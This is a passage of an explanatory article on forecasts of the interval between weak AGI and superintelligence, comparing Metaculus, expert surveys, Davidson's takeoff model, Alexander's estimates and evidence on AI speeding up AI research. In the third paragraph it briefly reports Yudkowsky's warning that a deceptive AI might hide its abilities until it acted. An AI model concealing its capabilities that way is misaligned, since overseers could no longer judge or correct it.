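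A gap of 28 months doesn't refute either man's view. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected the process to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on the starting point. Hanson expected it to take decades, which fits the forecast much less well.

A 28-month gap is also compatible with a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, because superintelligence could exist in a laboratory for years before it transforms the economy. For example, weak AGI might arrive in 2027 and superintelligence in 2030. World output could then double between 2030 and 2034, as companies build factories and robots, and double again in 2035 alone.

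The opposite combination is also possible. The gap could last ten years while regulation keeps AI out of most industries, and output could then double within a year without first doubling over four years. Yudkowsky has similarly warned that regulators could still be keeping self-driving cars off the market when AI ends the world, and that a deceptive AI might hide its abilities, which would keep growth low until it acted.

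Some people in AI safety would rather abandon the terms "fast" and "slow". They object that Christiano's thresholds are arbitrary, and that people who say "slow" often assume without argument that the public will have recognized the danger or that AI will be easier to make safe. They would prefer forecasts of the time between two specific milestones, as in casens's question. Defenders of the older terms reply that people have disagreed for a decade about whether progress will be smooth or abrupt, and that a list of dates hides this disagreement. They have a point, since a smooth process can still be very quick. Alexander imagined an AI whose IQ triples every year, which would take it from 66 to 200 in twelve months without any break in the trend.

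### Whether a crowd can forecast this at all

A more basic objection is that nobody should take such forecasts seriously. In *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, one user argued that no one had ever shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, especially for an event with no base rate (no record of how often similar things have happened). Another replied that the alternatives matter, and that they would trust Metaculus over a Twitter feed or a newspaper column on an unfamiliar topic. The sceptic answered that if all of these sources are noise, they are equally worthless.

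The defender's best evidence was that some people had seen recent progress coming. In late 2018 or early 2019, guests at dinner parties in the San Francisco Bay Area were already discussing what would follow if predicting text was the key to general intelligence. This suggests that well-informed people can sometimes foresee progress in AI. It is weak evidence about an open crowd, however, and the defender chose the example in hindsight.

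Sempere (2023) also argued in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Alexander (2023) found in *Through a glass darkly* that Metaculus had some predictive power on AI but was volatile and might overreact to single events. Expert surveys were not clearly better. In 2022, the experts often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached.

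By late 2026, enough results were in to check many shorter-term forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off, and AI experts did better. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin.

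Todd, whose forecasts were among the bolder ones, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters that summer had put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at only 5%.

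If the same bias affects casens's question, the real gap will be shorter than 28 months. But the forecasts that Todd scored were mostly about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, while casens's definition also requires cooking and professional sport. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Metaculus's earlier median for weak AGI, January 2026, was too early, though this may be due more to the Atari test than to the technology.

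Alexander has a different complaint, that Metaculus and prediction markets cover few questions and frustrate users by "gaming resolution criteria". This seems a little harsh on Metaculus, but people who want to know how quickly AI will become dangerous may well be dissatisfied with an answer that depends on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

He thinks AI forecasters can help, since they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. People can also cheaply ask them conditional questions, such as how long the gap would be if weak AGI came early or late. However, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field in which methods that work elsewhere seem to fail for both humans and machines.

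### Other estimates of the gap

Other estimates of the interval use different start and end points. Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a model of takeoff in 2023. Alexander gave his own figures in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026.

| Source | Clock starts when AI can | Clock stops when AI can | Estimate |
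|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | Pass the four weak AGI tests | Match the best humans at any task, including physical ones | Median 28.1 months, middle half 8.45 to 117 months |
| Müller and Bostrom | Do most jobs as well as a typical person | Greatly surpass every human in most jobs | Median expert: 10% chance within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Davidson | Do about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a professional | Very significantly surpass humans at about 100% of cognitive tasks | 1 to 12 months |
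| Astral Codex Ten | Do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Clearly beat the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% chance within 1 year, 50% within 4, 75% within 10 |

The experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey thought a fast takeoff was much less likely than Metaculus forecasters do now. The mid-2026 forecast gives about a 46% chance of a gap of two years or less, if a logistic curve fits its lower half. The experts gave 10%, even though they were counting from a more capable AI than weak AGI. But they answered before modern language models arrived.

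Davidson expected AGI to multiply the effort going into AI software by more than ten. The efficiency of that software was already doubling about once a year. If ten times the effort made progress ten times faster, efficiency would double about every five weeks and rise about a thousandfold in a year. The gains would probably be smaller, because discoveries get harder and researchers need computers for their experiments. Davidson also thought AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's work to being able to do all of it. Measuring from the 20% point instead of from AGI therefore lengthens the gap to superintelligence from at most a year to three or four years, with no change in the model.

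Alexander's quartiles of one and ten years are close to Metaculus's, but his median is 48 months, compared with 28. This is surprising because his forecast starts from an AGI much more capable than weak AGI, and its endpoint doesn't require robots. He expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, to shorten the gap, but calls the speed of that process one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He also gives even odds that AI will take more than ten years to go from being able to do most knowledge work to doing half of it. On his figures, superhuman AI would usually arrive before the economy had widely adopted human-level AI.

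Grilo's bet drew on a survey of AI researchers that asked only about the end date. In Tom Adamczewski's analysis, the median expert gave a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. These dates are far later than any the Metaculus forecasts imply. The experts disagreed widely, and the middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. Given the inaccurate forecast about mathematics, such surveys deserve less weight than their size suggests.

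In one Manifold market, users bet on whether six months or less will pass between AGI and superintelligence. The market uses monthly polls of the site's users, rather than fixed definitions, to decide whether each has arrived. The market's creator called other markets' criteria "arbitrary" because one person had chosen them. Polls avoid absurd criteria like the Atari test, but voters may raise their standards as AI improves, and the measured gap would then depend partly on how much their standards had changed.

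The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, measures takeoff from a milestone in the automation of AI research. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the period from the full automation of coding to an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines full automation of coding as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

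### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The shorter estimates depend on AI accelerating its own development, and the evidence for that is indirect. Todd notes that AI has improved faster since 2024, and that his early forecasts were too low partly because he half expected a return to the older pace. But more money and computing power could also explain the faster trend.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project set its date for the full automation of coding about three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By mid-2026, it had moved its dates slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. Todd estimates that actual progress is 70% to 90% as fast as in "AI 2027", the group's earlier and very aggressive scenario.

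Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that nobody can simply extend the trend, because AI could soon supply far more research talent than there is computing power for it to use. No one has seen how research progresses under those conditions, and he says it might fizzle out or "go vertical".

Christiano predicted a gradual acceleration, but a faster trend doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's view, since he also expects fairly steady growth until a sudden break. The effect on casens's question is also unclear. If forecasters had assumed no acceleration, and the whole gap consisted of software research, doubling the speed of that research would cut 28 months to 14. But some forecasters had probably already allowed for acceleration, and faster software research doesn't by itself produce the robots that casens's definition requires.
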